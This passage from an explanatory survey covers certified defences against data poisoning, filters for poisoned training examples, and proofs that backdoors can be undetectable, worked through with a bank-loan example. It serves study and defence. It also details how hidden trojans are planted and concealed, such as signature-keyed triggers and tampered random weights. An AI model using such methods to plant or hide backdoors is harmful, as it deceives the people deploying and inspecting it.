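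Suppose bagging with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) trains each model on 100 digits drawn at random from 60,000, and the attacker alters 600 of the 60,000 by a distance of at most u = 0.5 each. On average, each sample contains one altered image. Without noise, bagging guarantees nothing about a model whose sample contains any altered image. That is 63.4% of samples, so no lead in the vote is large enough to guarantee the prediction. With noise, a sample containing one altered image is still hard to tell from its clean version. The total variation distance between the two is at most 2Φ(u/2σ) − 1 = 0.38, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a sample with j altered images, replacing u with u√j gives 0.52 for two images and 0.61 for three.

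The defender weights these distances by how often each number of altered images turns up:

τ = Σ_j Pr(j altered images in the sample) · (2Φ(u√j / 2σ) − 1).

Here τ is 0.288. The poison can change the share of any answer by at most 28.8 percentage points, so a lead of more than 57.6 points is safe. RAB cannot guarantee a prediction against the same attack, because the changes to the images add up to a distance of 12.2, more than 24 standard deviations of the noise.

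If the attacker can also add a trigger of size 0.5 to the test input, unpoisoned samples also contribute to the sum, and τ rises to 0.501, slightly too high for this simple version of the calculation. Doubling the noise to σ = 1 lowers τ to 0.27, but the models must then train on much noisier digits.

Using total variation distance underestimates the protection. With no sampling and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it certifies changes up to 1.05σ, although the exact limit is 1.28σ. Rose and Oprea therefore use a family of measures called hockey-stick divergences. For two distributions P and Q and a number β, the measure is the largest value of P(A) − βQ(A) over all events A, with a small correction when β is below 1. Setting β to 1 gives the total variation distance, while larger values capture differences in rare outcomes that total variation treats too crudely. Hockey-stick divergences are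 a type of f-divergence, a broader class of measures that compare distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio between their densities.

Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown that the full hockey-stick family gives the best certificate possible from the vote shares alone. Rose and Oprea found a way to bound the family for combinations of sampling and noise. Their method exactly reproduces the BagFlip certificate and, for an attacker who replaces examples, the bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues. It also shows that BagFlip is slightly pessimistic, because its certificate is calculated for a learner given the identities of the records in its sample. The actual models never use this information, so they may be more robust than the certificate guarantees.

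The experiments used 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The gain over RAB was largest in a test on only the ones and sevens of MNIST. The attacker could change each poisoned image by a distance of 1 and add a trigger of the same size, but could not change the labels. RAB certified almost nothing once the attacker had altered more than 0.5% of the 13,007 training images. Rose and Oprea's method still certified over 45% of the test images as correct when the attacker had altered 2% of the training images, or about 260.

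Telling ones from sevens is among the easiest image recognition tasks, and the advantage of noise over plain bagging also disappears quickly as the changes get larger. On the full MNIST set without a trigger, the defender could tolerate substantially more poisoned images when the attacker was limited to a distance of 1 per image. At a distance of 2, the certificate was almost the same as if the attacker could replace each image entirely. Turning four black pixels white already uses up a distance of 2, and a three-by-three white square, the sort of patch many trojan experiments use as a trigger, uses up 3. So noise protects best against faint changes spread over the whole picture and adds little protection against an attacker willing to leave a visible mark.

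Label noise is even harder to use, because a picture remains recognisable when many of its hundreds of pixels are wrong, but it has only one label. Rose and Oprea kept the true label 90% of the time, and this beat plain bagging only on tasks with two classes. On the ones and sevens, they could certify some predictions with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned. For linear models that learn by least squares, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a formula in 2020 that gives a guarantee from label noise without training an ensemble, though the bound is looser.

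### Limiting what one record can do

Differential privacy is meant to stop people from working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A hospital that publishes a model, for example, can train it so that any one patient's record has almost no effect on it. This also limits an attacker, because a forged record has no more influence than a real one.

A private training procedure M is random, even for fixed data. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one inserted or deleted record, and for any set B of possible outcomes,

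Pr[M(D) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ B].

With ε = 0.1, inserting or deleting one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105. Most practical methods satisfy a weaker version, which adds a small constant δ to this bound.

To get a certificate, let the outcome be the answer that the trained model gives one applicant. If the attacker inserts or deletes r records, the bank can apply the inequality r times in a row, and the factor becomes e^(rε). Suppose the procedure produces a model that refuses the applicant with probability 0.9 and one that approves her with probability 0.1, and ε is 0.1. After r changes, the probability of refusal is at least 0.9 · e^(−0.1r), and that of approval is at most 0.1 · e^(0.1r). Refusal stays ahead as long as

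r < ln(0.9/0.1) / (2 · 0.1) = ln(9)/0.2 ≈ 10.99,

so the certificate covers 10 records. At that point refusal has a probability of at least 0.331 and approval at most 0.272. One more record and the two bounds cross. For altered records, which again count as two changes each, the limit is five.

This calculation ignores the fact that probabilities add up to 1. All answers other than refusal start with a combined probability of 0.1, and 16 changes can raise this to at most 0.1 · e^1.6, or 0.495. Refusal therefore keeps a probability above 0.5, so the true certificate covers 16 records.

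The prediction here is the most likely answer over many training runs. A bank that trains once and uses that model gets the other answer one time in ten, even without an attack. To use the certificate, the bank has to train many models and count their answers, as with the noisy copies.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, every record enters the current batch with a small probability γ. The trainer computes each batch record's gradient, which determines how that record would change the weights, and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length. The trainer then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC before updating the weights. However an attacker alters a record, the gradient it contributes to a step has length at most C, and the noise partly masks that contribution.

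Saxena and colleagues set σ to 3 and used batches of about 128 images, so each CIFAR-10 image had a 0.256% chance of entering any given batch. They observe that a step then behaves much like one in which the record always takes part but the noise is σ/γ, or about 1,172, times the record's push. Over eight passes through the data, or 3,125 steps, the pushes add up while the noise partly cancels, and the ratio of noise to push falls to about 21. By the formula for Gaussian noise, a prediction with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would then be safe against about 1.28 × 21, or 26, insertions and deletions. Longer training weakens the certificate, and four times as many passes would halve this rough estimate.

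Earlier certificates of this kind were either loose or faulty. A training run satisfies the privacy definition for many pairs of ε and δ at once, so a proof that uses only one pair loses precision. Some papers used a related measure, Rényi differential privacy, which is easier to add up over thousands of steps but also loses precision. Saxena and colleagues found a more serious problem in a 2023 paper by Liu and others. Its calculation ignored that several records in the same batch can move the model more than one can, so the argument did not support the radii it gave.

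Saxena and colleagues' remedy is to keep the whole list of pairs, known as the privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. This is the "dual" view in their paper's title. The "primal" view considers a test for which of two data sets produced a model, and plots the test's two kinds of error against each other. They prove that either view can be converted into the other without loss, even when the two data sets play different roles, for instance because one contains extra records. A practical advantage of the profile is that existing privacy software can numerically combine the profiles of thousands of training steps.

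They use this to treat insertions and deletions separately. An attacker who makes 100 changes might insert 100 records, delete 100, or mix the two, which makes 101 cases. Checking each case individually gives a stronger certificate than using a single profile for all of them. For DP-SGD, the result is the best possible from the vote shares alone. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method certified more images than the earlier style of privacy accounting.

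The profile also makes it possible to combine training against poison with noise against a trigger, even if the training isn't private in the usual sense. Take deep partition aggregation with N parts. If the defender picks one of the N models at random, the poison matters only if that model's part contains some. With R corrupted parts, this happens with probability R/N, and otherwise only the trigger can change the answer. The combined profile is therefore

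δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε),

where δ_b is the profile of the noise that the defender adds to the test input. With 100 parts, 10 of them corrupted, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this covers triggers up to a distance of 1.08σ. Without any poison, it would be 1.28σ.

This combination takes much less computation than RAB or DP-SGD. Rose and Oprea note that the defender trains the N models once and can reuse them for any number of certificates, because the only fresh randomness is in the choice of model and the test input.

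### Following the weights through training

Noise and privacy both change how the bank trains and reduce accuracy. The remaining approach trains one model in the usual way, with the starting weights and the order of the records fixed. The bank then works out which final weights the attacker could have produced by altering up to r records. If all of those models make the same prediction for the applicant, the prediction is safe. This guarantee requires no voting, has no sampling error, and holds even if the attacker knows the data, the starting weights and everything else about the training run.

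The set of reachable weights is hard to calculate because it has a complicated shape. Most tools therefore enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box defined by a lowest and highest value for each weight, and update these bounds at every training step. Abstract Gradient Training (Sosnin et al., 2025) works this way.

A tiny example shows how much the enclosure can lose. Suppose the bank estimates the share of bad loans in one town with a single weight w. It has ten past loans from there, marked 1 if they went bad and 0 if not, and each training step moves w a tenth of the way towards their average:

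new w = w − 0.1 · (w − average).

An attacker who changes one of the ten marks shifts the average by 0.1, so he cannot shift w by more than 0.1, however long training runs.

Simple interval arithmetic misses this. To find the highest possible new w, it takes the highest value of the first w in the formula and the lowest value of the second, although both are the same number. The uncertainty then grows by a tenth at each step, when it should shrink. After ten steps, the calculated bound on how far the attacker can shift w is 0.16, while the true limit is 0.065. After fifty steps the bound is 11.6, although w has to lie between 0 and 1.

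Such a calculation is sound, meaning that every guarantee it gives is true, but it is incomplete and often fails to give a guarantee where one would be justified. Real tools use better enclosures than this example. One of them, MIBP-CERT, solves an optimisation problem at each step to tighten the bounds. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) say in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* that methods of both kinds scale to large models but can still produce bounds too wide to be useful.

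Their own method is sound and complete. It writes all of training and the final prediction as one optimisation problem. Each record has an on-off variable for whether the attacker altered it, and at most r of these may be on. Other variables stand for the altered features and labels and for the weights after each step, and equations connect each step to the next. A solver then looks for the alteration that does the most harm. In the loan example, w would be the same variable wherever it occurred, so the answer would be exact.

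If the worst alteration leaves the prediction unchanged, the bank has a certificate. Otherwise, the solver has found a set of alterations that changes the prediction, so no valid certificate could exist. The looser methods can't distinguish a prediction that alterations can change from a safe one that they failed to certify.

Exact certification can take a long time to compute. Problems that mix on-off variables with ordinary ones are NP-hard, so in the worst case the time may grow exponentially with their size. Besides the variables for the records, the problem needs one on-off variable per neuron each time training uses a record. A network with 100 hidden neurons that passes ten times over 1,000 records would need a million of them. A linear model has no hidden neurons and needs only about 10,000, for a loss function that is flat on one side. Sosnin and colleagues achieved exact certification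 only for small linear models, and they present the method as a proof of concept that can show where the faster tools lose precision.

"Exact" also refers to one training run. The certificate holds for one random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the records, so a bank that retrains with another seed has to repeat the calculation. Each altered record also has to keep its original place in the order. The certificate doesn't cover inserting or deleting a record, because that would shift other records into different batches.

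An older way to get exact results is to replace the network with something easier to analyse. Certificates against false labels in graph neural networks use a linear approximation of training that becomes correct only as the network's width approaches infinity. Sosnin and colleagues note that for networks of ordinary width, even an exact solution to the approximate problem may not be complete.

### What each method covers

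| Method | What the attacker may alter in the training data | Changes to the test input | How tight the bound is | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all records (RAB) | Features of any number of records, up to a total distance | Covered if the defender adds noise there too | Best possible from the vote shares | 20-layer network, CIFAR-10 |
| Sampling and noise (Rose and Oprea) | Features and labels of a limited number of records | Covered | Exact for sampling alone, possibly loose with noise | 20-layer network, CIFAR-10 |
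| Private training (Saxena and colleagues) | Whole records, inserted or deleted | Covered if the defender adds noise there | Best possible from the vote shares | 18-layer network with pretrained weights, CIFAR-10 |
| Step-by-step bounds on the weights | Features, labels or whole records, but no insertions or deletions | Covered by some versions | Sound, sometimes too loose to use | Neural networks, with bounds that widen during training |
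| Mixed-integer programming (Sosnin and colleagues) | Features, labels or whole records, but no insertions or deletions | Inputs chosen in advance, with or without a trigger | Exact for one training run | Small linear models |

The right choice depends mostly on what the bank expects an attacker to do. If he invents whole applications, a limit on how far he moves each record doesn't help, and the bank needs private training or a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. If he can only nudge other people's figures, noise and sampling allow for many more altered records. The example of the applicant who asks for 20,013 doesn't fit neatly into either case. Her trigger is tiny in money terms, so noise of a few hundred on the requested amount would hide it with little loss of accuracy. But the attacker could have chosen a trigger in a field such as the branch code, where any change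 is a complete change and Gaussian noise makes no sense.

"Best possible" in the table means the best certificate that can be derived from the vote shares alone. Such a certificate must hold for every learning algorithm that could have produced those shares, including one that reverses all its answers when one particular record is present. Actual networks behave far more smoothly, and the mixed-integer method is precise because it uses this property. Rose and Oprea list as an open question whether smoothing could use such properties too.

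The 18-layer network, the largest in the table, is accurate partly because Saxena and colleagues started training it from weights that someone else had trained on ImageNet. Their certificate compares two training runs that both start from these weights, and it holds for any number of changed records up to the radius. It gives no protection if the ImageNet data were poisoned, or if whoever published the weights had already put a trojan in them.

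## Filtering poisoned examples out of the training data

If a bank could identify the forged records, it could delete them and train one ordinary model on the rest, without the accuracy loss of voting, noise or private training. But a filter needs a measurable difference between poisoned and clean records, and an adaptive attacker will try to remove that difference.

### Finding the direction of greatest spread

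In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for poisoned examples in a network's learned features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each input. If an attacker has added forged records labelled as good loans, that label covers both real good loans and bad loans that carry the trigger. The trigger predicts the label so well that training tends to amplify it, so the two groups can separate in the features even if they overlap in the raw data.

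The defender trains a network on all the data, including the poisoned examples. For each label, he collects the network's feature vectors for the examples with that label, subtracts their average and finds the direction in which they vary most, called the top singular direction. An example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. He deletes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as he thinks the attacker could have poisoned, and retrains from scratch.

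The theorem behind this assumes that a share ε of the examples with one label is poisoned, and that neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' average feature vectors. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the score separates the groups almost completely. Fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie above it, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie below it.

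For ε = 5%, the right-hand side is 120σ², so the averages must be about 11σ apart. This gap adds ε(1 − ε) · 120σ² = 5.7σ² to the variance along the line between the groups. Since neither group varies by more than σ² on its own, the top direction must lie close to that line. A smaller share of poison adds less variance and so needs a wider gap, about 77σ for 0.1%. These figures are for idealised distributions. For an actual data set, the constant 6 becomes 10, the gap at 5% rises to about 14σ, and the guarantee holds with at least 90% probability if there are enough examples.

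Suppose 250 of 5,000 examples are poisoned. Up to 12 of them can fall below the threshold, and up to 237 clean examples can lie above it. Almost 10% of the data could therefore lie above the threshold, but the algorithm deletes only 7.5%, or 375 examples. If those 237 clean examples had the highest scores, 112 poisoned examples would survive.

In practice the filter did much better than that. Tran and colleagues added small marks, such as a single coloured pixel, to CIFAR-10 images and gave them false labels. In the worst of their main tests, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but after retraining, the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, down from 74.2%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time.

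The theorem does not seem to explain this success. In one test, with 500 marked planes among 5,000 birds, the poison moved the average feature vector by 6.2. The poison made up one eleventh of the images, so its average must have been about 68 from the birds' average. The birds' standard deviation was about 17 in their most variable direction, so the gap was about 4σ. The theorem requires 8.1σ at that share of poison. The same calculation for marked cars among cats gives about 5.6σ. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the theorem's constants, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter could work in these experiments even though the guarantee does not cover them.

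Nobody can check the condition before training, because the features do not exist until a network has trained on the poisoned data. Even after training, measuring the gap requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The theorem also does not show that training must separate the groups, and other researchers have designed attacks that keep them together.

The filter can also use the wrong direction. If clean examples vary widely in some way unrelated to the poison, the poisoned examples can sit near their centre along the top direction, and the filter then deletes only clean examples. SPECTRE, a later method, first rescales the features so that clean data vary equally in every direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a guarantee for this kind of filter under a separation condition, and shows that filtering without the rescaling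 can fail under the same condition. Rescaling with an ordinary estimate of the variances can also fail, because the poison distorts the estimate. According to *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), the signal in models that write code may not lie along a single direction, so detectors for these models examine several.

A theory that could predict how an attack separates poisoned examples from clean ones would remove the need to assume that separation. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) take a step towards such a theory for linear regression by calculating how the share of poisoned examples and the strength of regularisation affect an attack. They find spectral traces of poisoning in the second derivatives of the trained model with respect to its input. Their evidence that the theory carries over to deep networks is experimental.

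### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Suppose a car dealer's customers borrow the exact price of a car, such as 20,013, and repay reliably. The bank's records would contain many odd amounts marked as good loans. A dishonest employee could have invented the same records, and no test of the data could tell the two cases apart because the data would be identical.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every filter has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed a model trained on this data towards "cat". Every altered picture was a plausible photograph of a cat in a hat, so a filter has no clear reason to reject it. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture makes ImageNet models answer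 "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the data.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a formal limit on detecting poisoned data in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their defender has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. The defender must decide whether an attacker replaced some examples with draws from a second, unknown distribution whose total variation distance from the clean one is at least 0.999. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which the detector does no better than a coin toss.

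If the number of possible examples is finite, the defender needs a training set roughly as large as the square root of that number. An attacker can draw poisoned examples from a small secret subset of the possibilities, so that each one looks normal and only repetitions reveal the attack. To keep the error below 10% against every attack, the defender would need at least 10^942 training examples for images in the MNIST format. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the lower bound is only about 10.

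This rules out a universal filter, but the theorem covers more than trojans. The clean data may have no more structure than random noise, and training on the second distribution need not teach the model anything harmful. Pichler and colleagues also give a small example of a working trojan. Their detector examines two-dimensional data along one fixed direction. The attacker knows this direction, and shifts points and flips their labels without changing the distribution along it. A standard statistical test did not detect the poisoning, although half of the 150 points were poisoned and the classifier's decision boundary had moved.

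### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues chose one they could tie to the attacker's success. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat" or "carries the trigger". Let g(k) be a model's average performance on unseen examples with a given feature after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the benefit of one more example. They assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin δ, than any other feature that occurs equally often. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for filtering out the weaker one instead.

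To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training image helps a model classify each other image. Training on poisoned images helps a model a great deal in classifying other poisoned images, because they all teach it the same trigger. The filter therefore looks for the set of p images with the largest difference between the average help they get from images inside the set and the average help they get from images outside it.

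If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, that set consists of exactly the poisoned images, with no misses and no false alarms. "Accurate enough" means that

δ > 2pC · √e · n^(1/4),

where n is the size of the training set, e is the mean squared error of the estimates and C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With 750 poisoned images among 50,000, δ has to exceed about 22,000 · C√e. The defender can measure e, but he cannot check δ without knowing the trigger.

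The defender also cannot carry out the search. There are more than 10^1,600 ways to choose 750 images from 50,000, the general problem is NP-hard, and the defender does not know p. Khaddaj and colleagues instead used a fast local search that repeatedly swaps images in and out of a candidate set. They then deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in its solutions, or 20% in one test with more poison. The guarantee does not cover this shortcut, so the results below are experimental. They show accuracy on images with the trigger in four of the eight tests. Without a defence, accuracy on clean images was about 87%.

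| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.90% | 30.99% | 20.17% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
| False labels, 5% | 10.67% | 13.33% | no result | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| Correct labels, adversarially altered images, 5% | 41.89% | 85.60% | 51.18% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| Correct labels, no adversarial alteration, 10% | 52.08% | 71.93% | 52.27% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

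The filter removed the trojan in all eight tests and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model with clean ones, did slightly better in six tests but failed in the test in the last row. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both come with theorems, but they failed against false labels, presumably because the separation they need was missing.

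The assumption about strength also failed once, in a test with 5% of the images poisoned. A random half of the data contained enough poisoned images for the model to learn the trigger completely, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random 30% samples instead, but they had noticed the problem by comparing the scores with the true list of poisoned images, which a bank would not have.

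An attacker could cause the same failure on purpose by adding more poison. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that a working trigger must be strong at some number of examples between zero and p. But a trigger can work without being strong at the number the defender happens to test, or stronger than every natural feature.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked what makes a learning problem vulnerable. Suppose the loan form has 30 numerical fields, and ten of them are always zero in ordinary applications. A rule that compares a weighted sum of the fields with a threshold can give those ten any weights without changing its decision on an ordinary applicant. An attacker can add bad loans with a nonzero value in one of these fields and mark them as good. A rule that fits all the records then has to treat that value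 as a strong sign of a good loan.

Manoj and Blum call this room for extra behaviour "memorisation capacity". It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that the available rules can label in every possible way while still answering correctly on ordinary data. For this form it is at least 10, which leaves room for ten different trojans at once. Memorisation capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension.

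They prove that such an attack is possible exactly when the capacity, counted over inputs that permitted triggers can produce, is at least one. The proof assumes that some available rule makes no mistakes on clean data, that the learner picks a rule that fits every training record, and that the trigger does not change an input's correct label. The number of poisoned records the attacker needs grows with the VC dimension but not with the number of clean records. For this form and a trigger that works 90% of the time, that number is a few hundred times an unspecified constant, whether the bank has ten thousand or ten million records.

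The capacity can also be zero. If ordinary applications fill the whole space of possible applications, any linear rule that differs from the true one misjudges some real applicants, so a trojan would show up as ordinary errors. Large neural networks can memorise even random labels, so they presumably have excess capacity.

The bank can also use training to test for poison. It looks for a rule that gives each application its recorded label, and gives the same label when any permitted trigger is added. On clean data, the true rule does this perfectly. Poisoned data includes forged records that are marked good but look just like bad loans with the trigger added, so no rule can match both labels. Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough records, the bank will with high probability either find a rule that resists the trigger or see an error too large for clean data.

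They also prove that filtering and robust learning are nearly the same problem. If at most a third of the records are poisoned, a bank with a good enough filter can learn a rule that resists every permitted trigger. Conversely, if at most a sixth are poisoned, a bank can build a filter from any robust learning method that tolerates twice the actual share of poisoned records. So within this framework, nobody can avoid the filtering problem by using a better training method.

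All of these algorithms require the bank to know the set of permitted triggers, and they guarantee nothing against a trigger outside it. The set can't include every possible change, because some changes turn a good loan into a bad one. Finding the robust rule may also be computationally infeasible, although efficient methods exist for linear rules and some simple sets of triggers.

### Attempts to assume less

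Some recent guarantees rest on different assumptions. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) assumes that its scores separate poisoned from clean examples at certain rates, then bounds the probability that the results fall short of those rates by chance. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the probability that the share it catches is more than five percentage points below the assumed rate is at most 0.7%. An attacker who makes the scores of poisoned and clean examples overlap violates the assumption, and the theorem does not bound how often the trigger works after retraining. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of triggers above a minimum size if random noise makes the model less confident in the attacker's chosen answer. Experiments support that condition for known attacks, but an attacker can try to use a smaller trigger or make the model react differently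 to noise.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) make a much bolder claim in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. Their theorem is that any poisoning that works can be detected in polynomial time with better odds than guessing, however much computing power the attacker has. They object that Khaddaj and colleagues' guarantee needs an extra assumption about the poison and a search that can take exponential time.

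Esfandiari and colleagues' test uses conformal prediction, which draws a region around a data set that should contain a new example with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method works for any distribution, as long as the order of the examples carries no information. If two sources of data are independent, an example should fall inside both regions at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. A lower rate is evidence that the sources are dependent, and the researchers argue that they must be dependent when an attack succeeds.

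This need not contradict Pichler and colleagues, whose theorem includes poison that has no effect. But "better than guessing" could mean being right 51% of the time, and the bank has to start from data it knows to be clean. Practical filters often need clean data too. The detector *SCR* (2026), for example, assumes a small set of labelled clean examples. Esfandiari and colleagues' definition of an attack covers altered records but not added ones, so their theorem does not apply to the employee who invents applications.

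A filter that catches only some of the poisoned examples may still be useful, because those examples can help the defender learn the general rule that decides what counts as a trigger. Blocking only the triggers already found would not stop an attacker who can make new ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot keep this rule secret in the way that cryptography protects a signing key. The model learned the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, so a defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples of triggers can learn it too. In experiments on language models, Kaneko found no trojan that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The defender still has to collect enough examples, and the proof does not apply to an attacker who writes a trojan directly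 into the weights.

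## Why inspecting a finished model cannot prove it clean

A bank that buys a finished model usually has no training data to filter. The company that made the model may have chosen the data, the code and the random numbers, and may have edited the weights afterwards. The bank can only test the model and, if the contract allows, read its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that testing alone cannot rule out a trojan, and that reading the weights cannot either for some kinds of model.

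### What "undetectable" means

Their definition compares the honest training algorithm, which the bank ordered, with a dishonest one that also returns a secret key. The trojan is undetectable with respect to the honest algorithm if the two algorithms produce computationally indistinguishable models, whatever the training data.

Black-box undetectability covers inspectors who see only the model's answers, and white-box undetectability covers those who also have the architecture and every weight. Both cover any efficient inspection method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

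Suppose the bank buys an inspection tool that passes 90% of honest models. If the trojan is white-box undetectable, the tool also passes 90% of trojaned models, up to a negligible difference. If one supplier in a hundred plants such trojans, a model that passes still has a one in a hundred chance of containing one. A stricter tool does not help, because one that never passed a trojaned model would also fail practically every honest model.

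Measuring accuracy is also a test, so a model with an undetectable trojan must be as accurate as an honestly trained one, and its triggers must be extremely rare among ordinary inputs. The argument extends to adversarial examples. If a training algorithm always produced models without adversarial examples, an attacker with an undetectable trojan for that algorithm could produce models in which every input has one, and no efficient test could tell them from the robust models. Goldwasser and colleagues see undetectable trojans as a major obstacle to certifying that a given classifier is robust.

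### Testers who can only ask questions

The black-box theorem applies to every training algorithm and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Most modern cryptography would fail without one-way functions, so this is about as weak as a cryptographic assumption can be.

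The proof uses digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. She uses the private key to sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody without the private key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing her signatures on many messages they chose. Cryptographers have shown that such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

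In the theorem, the triggers are inputs that contain a valid signature, which only the dishonest company can produce. On every other input, the trojaned model gives the same answer as the honest one. Suppose a tester without the private key could tell the two models apart by querying them. He must have submitted an input on which their answers differ, and that input contains a valid signature. Anyone could therefore forge a signature by running his procedure and searching its queries, so if forgery is infeasible, the test is too.

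For example, if each query has a chance of at most 2^−128 of containing a valid signature, the chance that a billion queries include one is at most about 3 × 10^−30. Choosing the queries cleverly does not help the tester, because any choice that raised this probability would be an attack on the signature scheme.

The theorem requires inputs with enough room for a signature, which typically takes several hundred bits. A large photograph can hold one in the least significant bits of its pixels. The last three digits of a loan amount are too short, and because they have only 1,000 possible values, the bank could try them all on a sample of refused applications. The applicant who asks for 20,013 would need to hide the rest of her signature elsewhere on the form.

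Signatures also protect the company's business, because customers who compare their altered applications still cannot alter a friend's. Goldwasser and colleagues call a trojan non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Even someone who reads the whole model cannot find a single trigger, because the model contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Kaneko proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy.

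However, reading the model may well reveal that it contains a trojan, because a signature check does not look like something ordinary training would produce. Goldwasser and colleagues think an attacker could disguise the check, but they could not prove that the disguise would work. An inspector who found the check could also use it to recognise triggers as they arrive.

### When the inspector can read every weight

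The white-box theorems apply to a narrower class of models, in which the first layer is random and training never changes it. One example is random Fourier features, a 2007 method that draws the first layer's weights from a normal distribution and passes the results through a cosine. Training sets only the weights that combine these random features into the model's output.

A dishonest company can follow this method exactly, on the bank's own data, except that it tampers with the random numbers for the first layer. The tampered numbers look normally distributed but contain a pattern that only the company knows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient inspector can tell the resulting model from an honest one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

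The theorem assumes that at least one of two problems about finding short vectors in lattices is hard, even for quantum computers. If an inspector could recognise trojaned models, a researcher could use his verdict to tell whether a list of numbers was truly random or contained the pattern. She would use the list as the first layer of a network, carry out the rest of the training, which is the same in both cases, and show him the model. But Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that telling closely related sources of numbers apart is as hard as the lattice problems, so the inspector would have given her a way to solve problems that the cryptography now replacing older systems relies on.

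This argument rules out every efficient method of inspection, including the spectral methods that Tran and colleagues used to find poisoned examples. It requires that the trained model decide each input by more than a tiny margin.

The trigger can be small. For inputs with d features, it changes about d^(1/c) of them and moves the input by a distance of 2d^(1/(2c)), where c is any constant the attacker fixes in advance. With a million features and c = 3, it changes about 100 features and moves the input by a distance of 20. But the lattice problem protecting the secret then has only about 100 dimensions, which is small by cryptographic standards. Shrinking the trigger therefore weakens the protection, and because the theorem describes what happens as d grows, it does not give a safe size for either the trigger or the lattice problem.

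Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer is again random, and the model gives a positive answer if the units' average output exceeds a threshold. For simplicity, they analyse a trojan that works in only one direction, for instance from refusal to approval. They only sketch the proof.

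That result rests on the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone will almost never have more than 21 members. If someone secretly introduces 50 people to one another, anyone with unlimited time could find the group, but no known efficient method reliably finds groups much smaller than the square root of the population, which is 100 here. The result assumes that no such method exists.

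A hidden trojan is useful to the company only if the key gives it an advantage over people without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the construction for random Fourier features fails this test, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had compared their triggers with natural adversarial examples at a distance of about √d, or 1,000 in the example above. But for any classifier, the decision boundary must come within roughly √d of a typical input, and it can come much closer.

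The proof of undetectability is still valid, so the outsider's attack must also work on models of this kind that have no trojan. If it worked only on trojaned models, the bank could use it as a test, which the theorem rules out. A bank that uses such a model is therefore vulnerable to anybody who knows the attack, even if its supplier is honest. The signature-based trojan does not have this flaw, because nobody without the key can find an input on which it changes the answer.

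### An inspector with unlimited computing power

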